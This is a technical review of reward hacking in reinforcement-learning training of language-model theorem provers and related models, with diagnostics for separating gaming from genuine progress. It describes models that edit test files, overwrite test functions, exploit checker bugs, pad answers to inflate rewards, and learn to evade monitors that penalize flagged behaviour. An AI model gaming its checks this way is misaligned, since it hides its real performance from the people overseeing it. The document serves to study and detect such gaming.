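A hand-written bonus can usually rise while the pass rate falls only if the policy can earn the bonus on failed attempts, and many provers can't. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded only complete proofs that Lean accepted, so its runs have no auxiliary reward to compare with the pass rate. Kim and Yun used tactic scores that are closely tied to Lean's verdict. Ji and colleagues tested extra bonuses, but the policy could earn them only after success.

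*TacticZero* (2021) trained a prover for HOL4, an older proof assistant, and gave every failed attempt a penalty of 5, partly to discourage the policy from collecting reward through "irrelevant progress" that did not lead to a proof. This is evidence that the designers expected gaming, but it doesn't establish how often it would have happened without the penalty.

The most informative tests would come from provers that earn substantial reward for partial work. One candidate is *Goedel-Code-Prover*, which proves properties of software. It uses a continuous score for how well the policy breaks a problem into parts, because the kernel's verdict alone gives too little guidance. A policy could in principle learn to produce decompositions that score well but are no easier to prove. Giving credit for lemmas carries a similar risk.

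*Granularity in Reward Shaping for Automated Theorem Proving Without Prior Knowledge* (Sena, 2025) reports a small experiment that illustrates the weaker form of the problem, in which a more detailed reward fails to produce more proofs. The experiment simulated Lean with two elementary theorems and 18 possible tactics. One agent received the same reward for every correct step, while the other received more for critical steps and lost reward as time passed. The second agent's reward settled within about 100 of the 1,000 training episodes, and it proved more when allowed only a few steps. With more steps, the first agent did about as well and sometimes better. The simulation had no real kernel and rewarded steps from a known proof, so it provides little evidence about language models that have to find their own proofs.

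The absence of a documented divergence is somewhat reassuring about rewards that stay close to the verdict, since those runs produced small gains or losses and no collapse that anyone traced to the bonus. It is much less reassuring about rewards for failed attempts. Even ten independent runs without a divergence would be weak evidence, because if a quarter of such runs diverged, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the ten did. Outside theorem proving, simple length penalties and prediction bonuses have caused collapses within short runs, so there is no good reason to think that hand-written rules are inherently safe.

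Published runs are probably also a favourable sample, because a team that sees its pass rate fall will usually change the reward, start again, and publish only the successful run. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* does report how its policy exploited a loose checker, but only after the team had repaired the reward and trained a strong prover with it. A team that dropped a bad bonus after a few days would have had much less reason to write about it.

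## Which patterns appear when the true reward is known?

Published prover runs include almost no documented cases of auxiliary reward diverging from kernel-verified success, so the best evidence of how the two diverge comes from other fields. In those fields, researchers have trained language models on a deliberately flawed reward while scoring the same answers with a better one. None of these experiments trained a theorem prover, so every comparison with a proof reward below is an analogy.

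Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why the better score is necessary. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) They consider a checker that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share *p* of answers, and a share *q* of the accepted ones are wrong, then *p*(1 − *q*) of all answers are correct. In an invented example, if acceptance rose from 50% to 60% while *q* rose from 10% to 30%, correct answers would fall from 45% to 42%.

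An ordinary training log contains *p* but not *q*. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Someone reading the answers may still notice the errors, but only if they already know what a correct answer is. *Countdown-Code* (2026) builds a check for correctness into the task. A model solves arithmetic puzzles and can edit both its solution file and the test file. The proxy reward depends on passing the tests and the true reward on getting the arithmetic right, so an attempt that passes the tests with a wrong solution is a hack. The LongCat prover exploited a similar loophole by editing the text around its theorems.

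### Explanations with an exact score

The most tightly controlled study is *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. A 4-billion-parameter model receives a software agent's request, such as sending an email containing personal data, along with the access rules and the decision to allow or block the request. It has to explain the decision in a few sentences. Each request is described by ten features with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that determines the decision regardless of the others.

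The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for explanations that are too long or name the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set of features that settles the decision. Recall is the largest share of any one such set that the explanation covers. Suppose the only such set has three features. An explanation that cites only those three scores 1. An explanation that cites those three and five others has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55.

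Copies of the model trained for 150 steps, either on this exact reward or on one of seven kinds of degraded reward. The exact reward scored every answer in every run. On rules the model never trained on, the true reward started at 0.731 and rose to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs with the exact reward. The degraded rewards produced four patterns.

**Padding** appeared under one degraded reward, which measures only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. It doesn't penalize irrelevant features, so a model can get full reward by citing almost everything. In one run, the proxy ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The gap opened within the first steps and kept growing. The model went from citing about six features to 7.5, but its answers got slightly shorter, so a plot of answer length would not have shown the padding. A reward for recall alone had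 a similar effect. The closest proof rewards are those that give credit for true but useless lemmas or for error-free tactics that leave the goal unchanged.

**Saturation.** Another reward checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. The model nearly always named it, so the proxy reached 1 almost immediately and stayed there, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true reward drifted down to 0.714. A format bonus that every attempt earns would also give no learning signal, but a prover would still learn from verified success.

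**Dilution.** A third reward randomly changed whether each feature counted as cited. With a 5% chance of error per feature, the true reward still rose to 0.821, but with 15% it ended at 0.678 and with 30% at 0.641. These last two results are about as bad as those from padding, but the proxy ended even lower than the true reward, so it would not have made these runs look successful. Under earlier optimizer settings, which included a higher learning rate and no limit on gradient size, the run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083. A tactic score that changes when Lean times out would resemble this noise, although timeouts are not purely random because they affect long proofs more often.

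Some rewards gave the wrong scores but did no harm because they ranked the answers nearly correctly. When the researchers deleted one access rule from the checker, the proxy ended at 0.619 and the true reward at 0.875, as good as with the exact reward. The gap is about as large as in the padding run, but here the true reward is the higher of the two. The error was harmless because lowering every score in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged. In theorem proving, the nearest equivalent is a bonus that only verified proofs can earn. It can change the order of the proofs, but if its weight is positive, it can't put a failed attempt above a proof.

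### Predicting the pattern before training

The researchers also wanted to know whether a developer could predict the pattern without training a model. They wrote test explanations of known quality, some faithful, some padded and some with the wrong decision, and compared pairs with different true rewards. The selection error is the share of these pairs in which the degraded reward gave the worse explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half. A reward that ranks perfectly has a selection error of 0, and one whose scores are unrelated to quality has 0.5. Their other predictor is the sign of the gap, which is positive if the degraded reward is too high on average and negative if it is too low.

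The table gives one run for each reward. The last column compares the final true reward with the average of the two runs on the exact reward.

| Training reward | Selection error | Average gap | Steps with an update | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55% | 0.204 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.179 |
| Right decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.158 |
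| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.193 |
| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.230 |
| Some features treated as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94% | 0.027 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89% | −0.003 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.006 |

Rewards with a small selection error did little harm, whether they were too generous or too harsh. When the error was larger, generous rewards led to padding or saturation, and harsh ones led to dilution. The fitted loss is a constant times the selection error times the share of steps with an update, where the constant is 1.81 for generous rewards and 0.77 for harsh ones. For the sufficiency reward, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the actual loss of 0.204. For the reward that checked only the decision, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual loss.

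This formula did not predict the size of the damage when the experiment was repeated. The researchers had measured these selection errors after the original runs finished, so the fit described results they already knew. They then repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. In the first set of repeats, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the sufficiency reward, but the actual loss was 0.084. Across ten repeats, that loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. Changing the number of trainable parameters or their numerical precision did not explain the difference.

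The same patterns reappeared. The sufficiency reward lowered the true reward in all ten repeats, by more than two standard errors in seven, and generous rewards again did more damage for a given selection error. The loss from the sufficiency reward also depended on the model's initial skill, rising from 0.017 to 0.087 when the researchers gave the second model more preparatory training. A weak policy may be unable to exploit a bad reward, so a pilot run that shows no harm with a small prover wouldn't guarantee that the reward is safe for a stronger one.

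Developers could apply the same test to proof rewards. Ding and colleagues nearly did this when they compared progress measures for chip proofs. Their best measure had the equivalent of a selection error of about 0.24, slightly worse than the sufficiency reward's.

### Rewarded habits

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, even the worst rewards lowered the true reward only moderately under the final training settings. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found a much wider range of outcomes in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using the simpler task of adding and subtracting decimal numbers. They inserted specific errors into a perfect checker and measured true accuracy at every step.

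In two of their experiments, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and then mostly did the sum properly. Accuracy rose, then levelled off below the level reached with the perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write a program and invent its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. A format bonus is more like the "Certainly" case, because a tidy answer can still contain a proof. A bonus for calling automated tactics could work like the "python" case if the policy called them in place of an argument, as Kim and Yun's prover did with `omega`.

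Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They compute each answer's advantage from the true reward and average it over the answers that contain the rewarded pattern. Common patterns with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative average tended to disappear during training.

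The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training would go. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right number, training reached a plateau. Another version accepted only the close answers on one side of the right number. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Giving credit for a nearly finished proof is loosely similar, since it also rewards being close.

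Rejecting correct answers was less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A format gate that gives zero reward to a valid but malformed proof should likewise delay progress more than it distorts it.

Provers usually train on verified success as well, so it matters whether some correct feedback is enough. Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on some of the steps. Using it on one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but "python" still led to collapse. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse. In most of these mixed runs, the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct work, so a bonus that stays at its maximum doesn't show that the policy has stopped improving.

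### A bonus on top of a sound reward

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the set-up most like a prover's combined reward. A language model scored each answer for quality, and a second check added 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. The quality score alone served as the gold signal. The researchers tested these bonuses on general instructions and medical questions, eight combinations in all.

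In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the quality score levelled off or fell. The other two did not show this pattern, perhaps because the model rarely produced the rewarded feature, so training had little chance to reinforce it. The self-praise bonus hurt task performance the most. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

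The divergence began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began earlier when the rewarded feature was more common in successful answers during the first 60 steps. For medical questions, blessings were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and the policy was exploiting the bonus for them by step 68. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers, and exploitation began around step 460. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it suggests that an auxiliary reward isn't necessarily safe just because it correlates with verified success early in training. The policy may learn the rewarded habit sooner because the reward for real success also reinforces it.

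The gap in this experiment is the total minus the quality score, so it always equals 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus. It measures how often the policy shows the habit, not how much harm the habit does. The same is true of the gap between a prover's total reward and its pass rate if the only extra reward is a fixed bonus.

### Learned scores for single steps

A learned model that scores each step of a proof would probably be riskier than a fixed bonus. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The only reward came from models that grade the steps of informal solutions. It rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style. The low accuracy alone is unsurprising, because these problems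 are very hard for a model of that size, but the reward did not reflect it.

The policies trained with the two step-level graders behaved in opposite ways. One grader estimates the chance of success after each step, and its last estimate served as the reward. The policy trained on it wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. The other grader looks for the first error, and its lowest step score served as the reward. The policy trained on it wrote very little, which left few steps that could be wrong. A proof reward based on the worst tactic could likewise favour attempts that do very little.

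### Why the direction of the curves matters

Medical advice and scientific explanations have no exact checker, so developers often write a list of criteria for each question, called a rubric, and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models this way with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions, and the stronger judge's score served as the gold score.

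For an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the gold score with learned reward models.

Yang and colleagues look for proxy and gold curves that move apart, and do not interpret the size of the gap. If the cheap judge always scored answers 30 points too high, there would be a 30-point gap even if the policy never exploited it, but a constant bias can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. This reasoning doesn't rule out a bias that changes as the answers change. If the gold judge penalized lists, for example, its score could fall as lists became more common even if the answers were no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also examined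 the answers and found that those from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which supports their reading. In theorem proving, the closest equivalent to the cheap judge's score is an elaborate format score, such as one that counts tactic blocks in the reasoning.

The medical decline is small, about three points in a single run, and measuring it from the highest of many noisy evaluations exaggerates it. The science run is much stronger evidence because its gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

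To reduce the exploitation, Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raised the reward. Leaving out about half raised the late gold score of the 8-billion-parameter model by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine. The science result suggests that a fixed list of criteria is part of the problem, though the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The medical gains are less certain. With a 4-billion-parameter model, one run with half the criteria left out averaged 26.2%, three points above the run that used them all, but a repeat averaged 23.1%, which was no improvement.

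### Counting false credit

Yang and colleagues also counted the criteria that the cheap judge accepted and the gold judge rejected, which they call overclaim. By step 600 of the medical run, the cheap judge accepted 87.7% of the desirable criteria and the gold judge accepted 48.7%. Overclaim was 41.5%, and the reverse error was only 2.5%. The difference between these errors equals the 39-point gap between the judges' acceptance rates, so almost all of the gap was undeserved credit.

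Overclaim includes credit that was already false before training, so it responds slowly when the policy starts to exploit the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) look only at new credit. Every 25 training steps, they find the criteria that the training judge accepts but did not accept at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that three stronger judges all reject.

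As an invented example, suppose a policy is graded on 1,000 equally weighted criteria. The training judge accepts 500, and 50 of those are false credit. By the next checkpoint it accepts 20 more, of which 15 are false. Overclaim has risen only from 5% to 6.5% of all criteria, but the exploitation rate is 75% of the newly accepted ones, so most of the policy's apparent improvement between the checkpoints isn't real.

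Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, which agreed with the stronger judges on about 80% of criteria, or a strong one, which agreed on 92%. In training with the weak judge, that judge's score rose sharply while the stronger judges' score soon levelled off. The exploitation rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the training judge's score and the stronger judges' score rose together, and the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The medical model trained with the weak judge also peaked at step 200 on an outside benchmark and then lost a quarter of its gain.

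The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its trend. A borderline answer may pass at one checkpoint and fail at the next by chance, and it counts as new credit each time it passes again. As real improvement slows, such cases could make up more of the new credit and raise the rate. The rate stayed flat under the strong judge, so this probably does not explain the whole rise. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion, on the other hand, probably makes the rate too low.

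The training judge gave false credit in three ways, about equally often: it accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The first error clearly parallels the failed Lean proof of "s and t and s", which established only "s and t". A learned score for how well a policy breaks a theorem into lemmas could make the same mistake by rewarding a plan that omits an essential lemma.

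Some problems remained even with the strong judge. In the medical run, the three reference models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Lemma credit could fail in the same way, because it also rewards a policy for adding things.

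## How can gaming be told from harmless divergence?

Researchers planted the flaw themselves in the experiments with a known true reward, so they could trace padding, saturation, dilution and harmless gaps to their causes. A prover developer sees only the curves, and each shape can be explained with or without gaming. Choosing between the two explanations usually takes a further observation.

| Curves | If the policy is gaming | If it is not | What separates the two |
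|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | Its proofs exploit a hole in the checker | It is learning to prove theorems | The audited pass rate |
| Auxiliary reward up, pass rate flat | It collects credit for steps that lead nowhere | It is getting closer to proofs of hard theorems | Whether a fixed prover can finish more of its high-credit failures than before |
| Auxiliary reward up, pass rate down | The rewarded habit is crowding out real proofs | The theorems got harder, more attempts time out, or the optimizer is failing | The pass rate on fixed theorems with a long time limit, then a run without the bonus |
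| Auxiliary reward at its maximum | Every attempt shows a habit that costs proofs | It has learned the format its developers wanted | The pass rate on the same theorems before and after the rise |
| Training pass rate up, held-out pass rate flat | Its training proofs exploit a flaw in the training checker or statements | It has memorized familiar theorems, or the held-out ones are too hard | A strict audit of the training proofs |
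| Pass@1 up, pass@k down | It repeats one style of attempt because the bonus pays for it | Training on the verdict alone also narrows the policy | Pass@k in a run without the bonus |

Training looks healthy when auxiliary reward and kernel-verified success rise together, but this evidence is only as reliable as the audit. Bodla and Yang report that the Lean bug DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. People normally replace `apply?` with whatever it finds, so counting finished proofs that still contained it would have given a developer a clue, even without an axiom check.

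The last row needs a comparison run because narrowing is common. Milikic and colleagues saw pass@32 fall slightly even when Lean supplied every verdict. Partial credit may add to the effect. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewarding code-writing models for the share of tests a program passes with rewarding them only when it passes every test. Training with partial credit led to slightly higher pass@1 but lower pass@k at larger k.

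### Auxiliary reward up, pass rate flat

A flat pass rate is the hardest shape to interpret. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a shift towards outputs that score well on the proxy while the true objective gets worse. A flat pass rate doesn't meet that definition, but the policy may still be gaming the bonus.

The best argument for patience is that a proof needs every step to be right, so most early progress barely shows in the pass rate. Kim and Yun write the chance of completing an unfinished proof as the product of the chances that each remaining step avoids an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theorem takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right 30% of the time. Its pass rate is 0.3¹⁰, or 0.0006%. If it improves to 50%, the pass rate is still only 0.1%, too low to detect reliably in a few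 hundred attempts. At 70% the pass rate reaches 2.8%, and at 80% it is 10.7%. A reward for error-free steps would rise throughout, while the pass rate would look flat for much of that time.

The same formula counts every error-free step as one fewer left to get right, which is true only if the proof needed that step. A policy that learns to add unneeded steps, like the nine substitutions by Kim and Yun's prover, will raise its share of error-free tactics without getting closer to a proof.

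Evidence from programming supports both sides. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied tasks that a model had never solved in any sampled attempt. A reward for the share of tests passed got training started but quickly levelled off. The researchers then switched to a reward for passing every test. Fewer than 1% of the model's programs did so for about 450 steps, after which training began to reinforce a successful approach. Anyone who judged the run by its success rate during those steps would probably have abandoned it.

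*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward* found that partial credit clearly helped early in training but didn't raise the final level. On the training set, a model trained with partial credit and one trained without it agreed on 97% of tasks. Both solved 2,650, both failed 774, and only one of them solved the remaining 97. If partial credit had made many hard problems solvable, the two models should have differed on more tasks.

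The two results don't necessarily conflict, because *RL Grokking Recipe* picked tasks with no successes, while the other study's models could solve most of their tasks. A long flat stretch in verified success is therefore less concerning for theorems that a prover has never proved than for a mixed training set.

### How long to wait

The 450 steps don't show how long a rising bonus should be tolerated, because the researchers had already switched off partial credit and the model had none to game. Steps also differ in size between runs. *RL Grokking Recipe* used a learning rate of 0.0000005, a twentieth of Kim and Yun's, although Kim and Yun trained only a small set of added weights, which usually requires a higher rate.

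Gaming can take hold within 100 steps. Yu's length penalty ruined accuracy within 40. In *Steering RL Training*, a forum post about a 4-billion-parameter model that solves programming problems, the model learned within 80 to 100 steps to overwrite the function that tested its code. A developer who waited 450 steps for the first proofs could lose most of a run to gaming.

A run should get the benefit of the doubt while something other than the auxiliary reward shows progress, which is probably a better limit than a fixed number of steps. For example, a fixed prover might finish more of the policy's failed attempts, or the policy might prove theorems it hadn't proved before. If two or three checkpoints in a row show neither, and each test was large enough to detect a useful improvement, gaming becomes the better working assumption. The benefit of the doubt should also end if the auxiliary reward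 levels off without such progress. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that the run may still succeed after that, but because of the plain reward.

Some first proofs during training are due to luck rather than learning. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump* (2026) trained a model on 512 coding problems, with eight attempts at each problem per step. Across four pairs of consecutive steps, there were 633 cases in which every attempt at a problem failed at the first step. In 83 of them (13%), at least one attempt succeeded at the next step. A model that was not learning, with a constant 1.7% chance of success per attempt, would produce the same result. A developer should therefore give the initial policy as many fresh attempts at the same theorems as the trained policy had, and count how many it proves.

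The researchers looked for a measure that separates problems about to be solved for the first time from those that stay unsolved. They tried one based on the entropy of the model's choices, which averaged 1.10 for the problems that were then solved and 1.07 for the rest. They call this result preliminary, and such a small difference would be little help in deciding whether to keep waiting for a proof of a particular theorem.

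### Credit on failed attempts

Splitting the auxiliary reward by outcome should come first because it requires no extra compute. If the reward on failed attempts has stayed flat, the rise does not come from failures, but if it has risen, the failed attempts should be inspected. The comparison should use the same theorems at both checkpoints, because once the policy starts to prove the easier ones, the remaining failures are on harder theorems.

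This check is still needed when failure is penalized. *TacticZero* gave its policy 0.1 for creating new subgoals, 0.2 for solving one, −0.1 for any other step, and −5 at the end of a failed attempt. A failed 20-step attempt that creates and solves ten trivial subgoals earns 3 before the penalty and −2 after it. A failed attempt that tries 20 sensible tactics, none of which happens to change the subgoals, scores −7. The penalty makes any proof far better than any failure, but it is the same for both failures, so the attempt with trivial subgoals still scores 5 points more.

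### Handing failures to a fixed prover

If high-credit failures really are closer to proofs, another prover should find them easier to finish. A developer can test this directly:

1. Choose a prover that will not change, such as the initial policy, and a fixed number of attempts.
2. At each checkpoint, sample high-credit failures on the same set of theorems.
3. Cut each one just before its first error, and have the fixed prover continue from there.
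4. Record how often the kernel accepts the finished proof.
5. Give the fixed prover the bare theorems too, with the same number of attempts.

The failed proof of "s and t and s" from the start of this reference shows why the last step matters. Its three `have` lines leave the goal untouched, so a competent prover would finish the proof with or without them. An attempt helps only if the fixed prover does better starting from it than from scratch. The prover may even do worse, because an error-free step can make a provable goal unprovable, for example by committing to the false half of an "or".

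This procedure estimates the chance that a partial proof can still become a valid one, which Kim and Yun treat as the ideal value of a proof state. They mention Wang and colleagues (2024), who scored steps of informal solutions similarly, by the share of continuations that succeeded. Nobody appears to have published the test as a check on a prover's training run.

The test needs roughly 680 failures at each checkpoint to tell a 10% completion rate from 15%, and more if many of them come from the same theorem. If the fixed prover finishes nothing with or without the partial proof, the test is uninformative, and the developer should try a stronger prover or more attempts. The policy being trained is a poor choice for this prover, because it may get better at finishing proofs while its partial proofs stay the same.

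### Counting habits

Counts are easy to compute and can show how the policy earns its credit. For lemma credit, useful counts include the share of lemmas that a single automated tactic proves and the share that are never used later. For tactic credit, a developer can count repeated tactics and facts that merely restate an assumption. Length is worth plotting for any bonus, but stable length does not prove good behaviour, since the padding run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* produced slightly shorter answers.

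Each count needs a baseline from before training. In *Steering RL Training*, the share of attempts in which the model tried to overwrite the test function rose from 0.09% before training to about 93% afterwards, an increase that is hard to explain as harmless. But odd behaviour isn't always a response to the bonus. Kim and Yun print a failed proof that STP-Lean wrote before they trained it on tactic scores, and it ends with the instruction `<;> assumption` nine times in a row.

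Counts of gaming should include cases where the answer is correct. About 14% of the coding model's answers were correct but also included an attempt to overwrite the test. A developer who looked only at failures would have missed these answers, and in some runs, answers that didn't solve the problem later replaced them.

Counting can only detect habits that someone has thought to look for. It also can't establish that a habit is harmful. A policy may restate its assumptions more often because that helps it keep track of a long proof.

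### Training without the bonus

The most direct way to learn what a bonus does is to train the same starting model on the same theorems without it. *Steering RL Training* used this design, with a baseline trained on the same programming problems after the researchers had closed the loophole. The baseline almost never tried to cheat, so the loophole was responsible for the successful cheating in 79% of answers from the model trained with it open.

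If the pass rate rises without the bonus and stays flat with it, the bonus is reducing the number of proofs found. If the pass rate stays flat in both runs, the theorems may be too hard, and the bonus has done no visible harm yet. Neither result alone establishes gaming. Wang's household agents did worse with a bonus made of random noise, which they had no way to game.

One pair of runs can easily mislead. *Steering RL Training* repeated each set-up three times, and with some of its countermeasures only one of the three runs learned to cheat. If a bonus leads to gaming in a third of runs, there is a two-in-three chance that a single run won't show it, and about a 30% chance that none of three runs will.

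Copying a checkpoint and continuing with a different reward takes less compute than training again from scratch. Beigi, Jin and Huang did this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) with a coding model that was cheating on about 40% of its attempts. When they switched to an accurate reward, cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps. A run that short might be enough for a prover if the pass rate isn't too low to measure.

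### Reading the failures

Someone should also read a random sample of high-credit failures. This can uncover a trick that nobody thought to count, as when Liu and colleagues found their policy citing invented rules, and it is the easiest way to notice a case like the nine substitutions.

The sample should mix early and late checkpoints, and the reader shouldn't know which is which, because someone who expects gaming will otherwise find it in ordinary clumsy proofs. For each attempt, the reader can record whether any step made the remaining goal easier. Fifty attempts are enough to find a common form of gaming but not to rule out a rare one. If none of the 50 shows gaming, the true share could still be about 6%.

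A language model could read many more attempts, but its judgements need checking too. *Steering RL Training* found it harder than expected to design a judge that detects cheating accurately, even for a loophole the researchers had created. It also found that policies learned to exploit flaws in the monitors once training penalized what the monitors flagged. Developers should therefore keep at least one of these tests out of the reward.

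### General detectors

Some researchers have tried to build detectors that work for many kinds of reward. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors. One compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its usual value, and another checks for a drop in the correlation between the two. They tested the combination on agents that play Atari games, control simulated robots and navigate grids, and compared its alarms with three experts' labels for 2,156 episodes. The experts agreed with 78.4% of the alarms (precision), and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking (recall).

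A later version of the paper reports the same two figures for its Evaluator Stress Test, which alters an output's superficial features but not its substance and checks whether the score changes. Since the figures predate the stress test, they are better evidence for the original six detectors than for the test.

They also depend on how common hacking is. Experts found it in 21.3% of the labelled episodes, which implies that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. If only 2% of episodes involved hacking and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 21%. One of the study's baselines, a simple threshold on a ratio, had a precision of only 42.3% even on the original episodes. An automatic alarm on the two curves in prover training probably wouldn't do much better.

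The same study gives some reason not to assume that extra rewards lead to gaming. In its controlled experiments, agents with frequent rewards hacked the reward less often than agents with rare ones, although how closely the reward matched the true objective mattered more.

The stress test could be adapted to provers, though nobody seems to have tried this. A developer could delete unused facts and duplicate lemmas from a failed attempt and recompute its auxiliary reward. If most of the reward disappears, that portion came from padding.

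Beigi and colleagues look for a signal inside the model before hacking becomes common. The signal, which they call PRIME after the title of their paper, has three parts: whether the model can tell that a solution is wrong, predict that the flawed tests will accept it, and explain how to exploit the difference. They show the model a fixed set of programs that pass the flawed tests but fail the complete ones, and ask about each. Two other language models grade the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three grades are at least 4.

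On average, the score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became sustained. Beigi and colleagues define sustained hacking as hacks in at least 25% of attempts at two consecutive evaluations. The score also helped predict later hacking better than the current hacking rate alone. At checkpoints where less than 5% of attempts were hacks, the hacking rate reached an average of 37% within 20 steps if the score was high, compared with 5% if it was low.

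This warning comes meaningfully earlier than visible hacking, but a prover developer might not gain much from it. The true success rate, measured as the share of programs that passed the complete tests, peaked near step 100 and had started to fall before the PRIME score reached its threshold. Beigi and colleagues' model never trained on the complete tests, whereas a prover's log contains the kernel's result for every attempt. Comparing the curves might therefore have given a warning about as early, although confirming a peak takes a few more checkpoints.

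A model can have a high score without currently hacking. After the switch to an accurate reward, hacking fell to 3% but the score stayed near 0.73. When the researchers restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score seems to measure the model's ability to hack.

Using PRIME on provers would also raise practical problems. Its questions require a model that can discuss its work in ordinary language, but Kim and Yun's provers write only Lean. Beigi and colleagues can detect a similar signal in the model's internal activations, slightly earlier than in its replies, but they located it using a checkpoint from step 200, when hacking was already widespread. Both methods need examples of the exploit, which a developer may not have.

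The six detectors have not been tested on proof attempts, and Beigi and colleagues tested only coding models with three known loopholes. No one has shown that either method can distinguish a prover that pads its failed attempts from one that is slowly approaching its first proofs. Mahmoud and colleagues propose another signal, computed from the policy's own log-probabilities, which detected when a policy trained with a weak judge stopped improving. This signal needs no checker, so it is less useful to a developer who already has one.

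### Diagnosing one log

This invented run combines several of these tests. A prover earns a reward of 1 for a verified proof, plus a small bonus for lemma credit, which is the share of its proposed lemmas that Lean accepts. Every 100 steps, the developer tests it on the same 500 theorems, with eight attempts at each, and gives 400 high-credit failures to the initial policy. Those failures always come from the same theorems in the same proportions. Without help, the initial policy proves 6% of these theorems within the allowed number of attempts.

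| Step | Lemma credit | Audited pass rate | Lemma credit on failures | Failures the initial policy finishes | Lemmas that one automated tactic proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 10% | 0.24 | 12% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 11% | 0.35 | 17% | 22% |
| 200 | 0.52 | 11% | 0.48 | 18% | 27% |
| 300 | 0.68 | 11% | 0.66 | 11% | 55% |
| 400 | 0.84 | 10% | 0.84 | 7% | 78% |

Lemma credit nearly triples while the pass rate barely changes. With 4,000 attempts per checkpoint, chance could explain a one-percentage-point change in the pass rate. The rise in lemma credit comes from failed attempts, so those attempts need explaining.

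At step 200, it is reasonable to let training continue. The initial policy completes 18% of the failed proof attempts it receives, up from 12%, a rise of more than two standard errors. The lemmas are only slightly more trivial than before. The trained policy seems to be making partial progress that has not yet produced many complete proofs.

By step 300, that explanation no longer fits. Lemma credit has risen faster than ever, but the completion rate has dropped to 11%, and a single automated tactic now proves more than half of the lemmas. At step 400, the initial policy does little better with the lemmas than without them. The test set has not changed, so harder theorems can't be the cause, and a failing optimizer wouldn't normally make credit rise so steadily.

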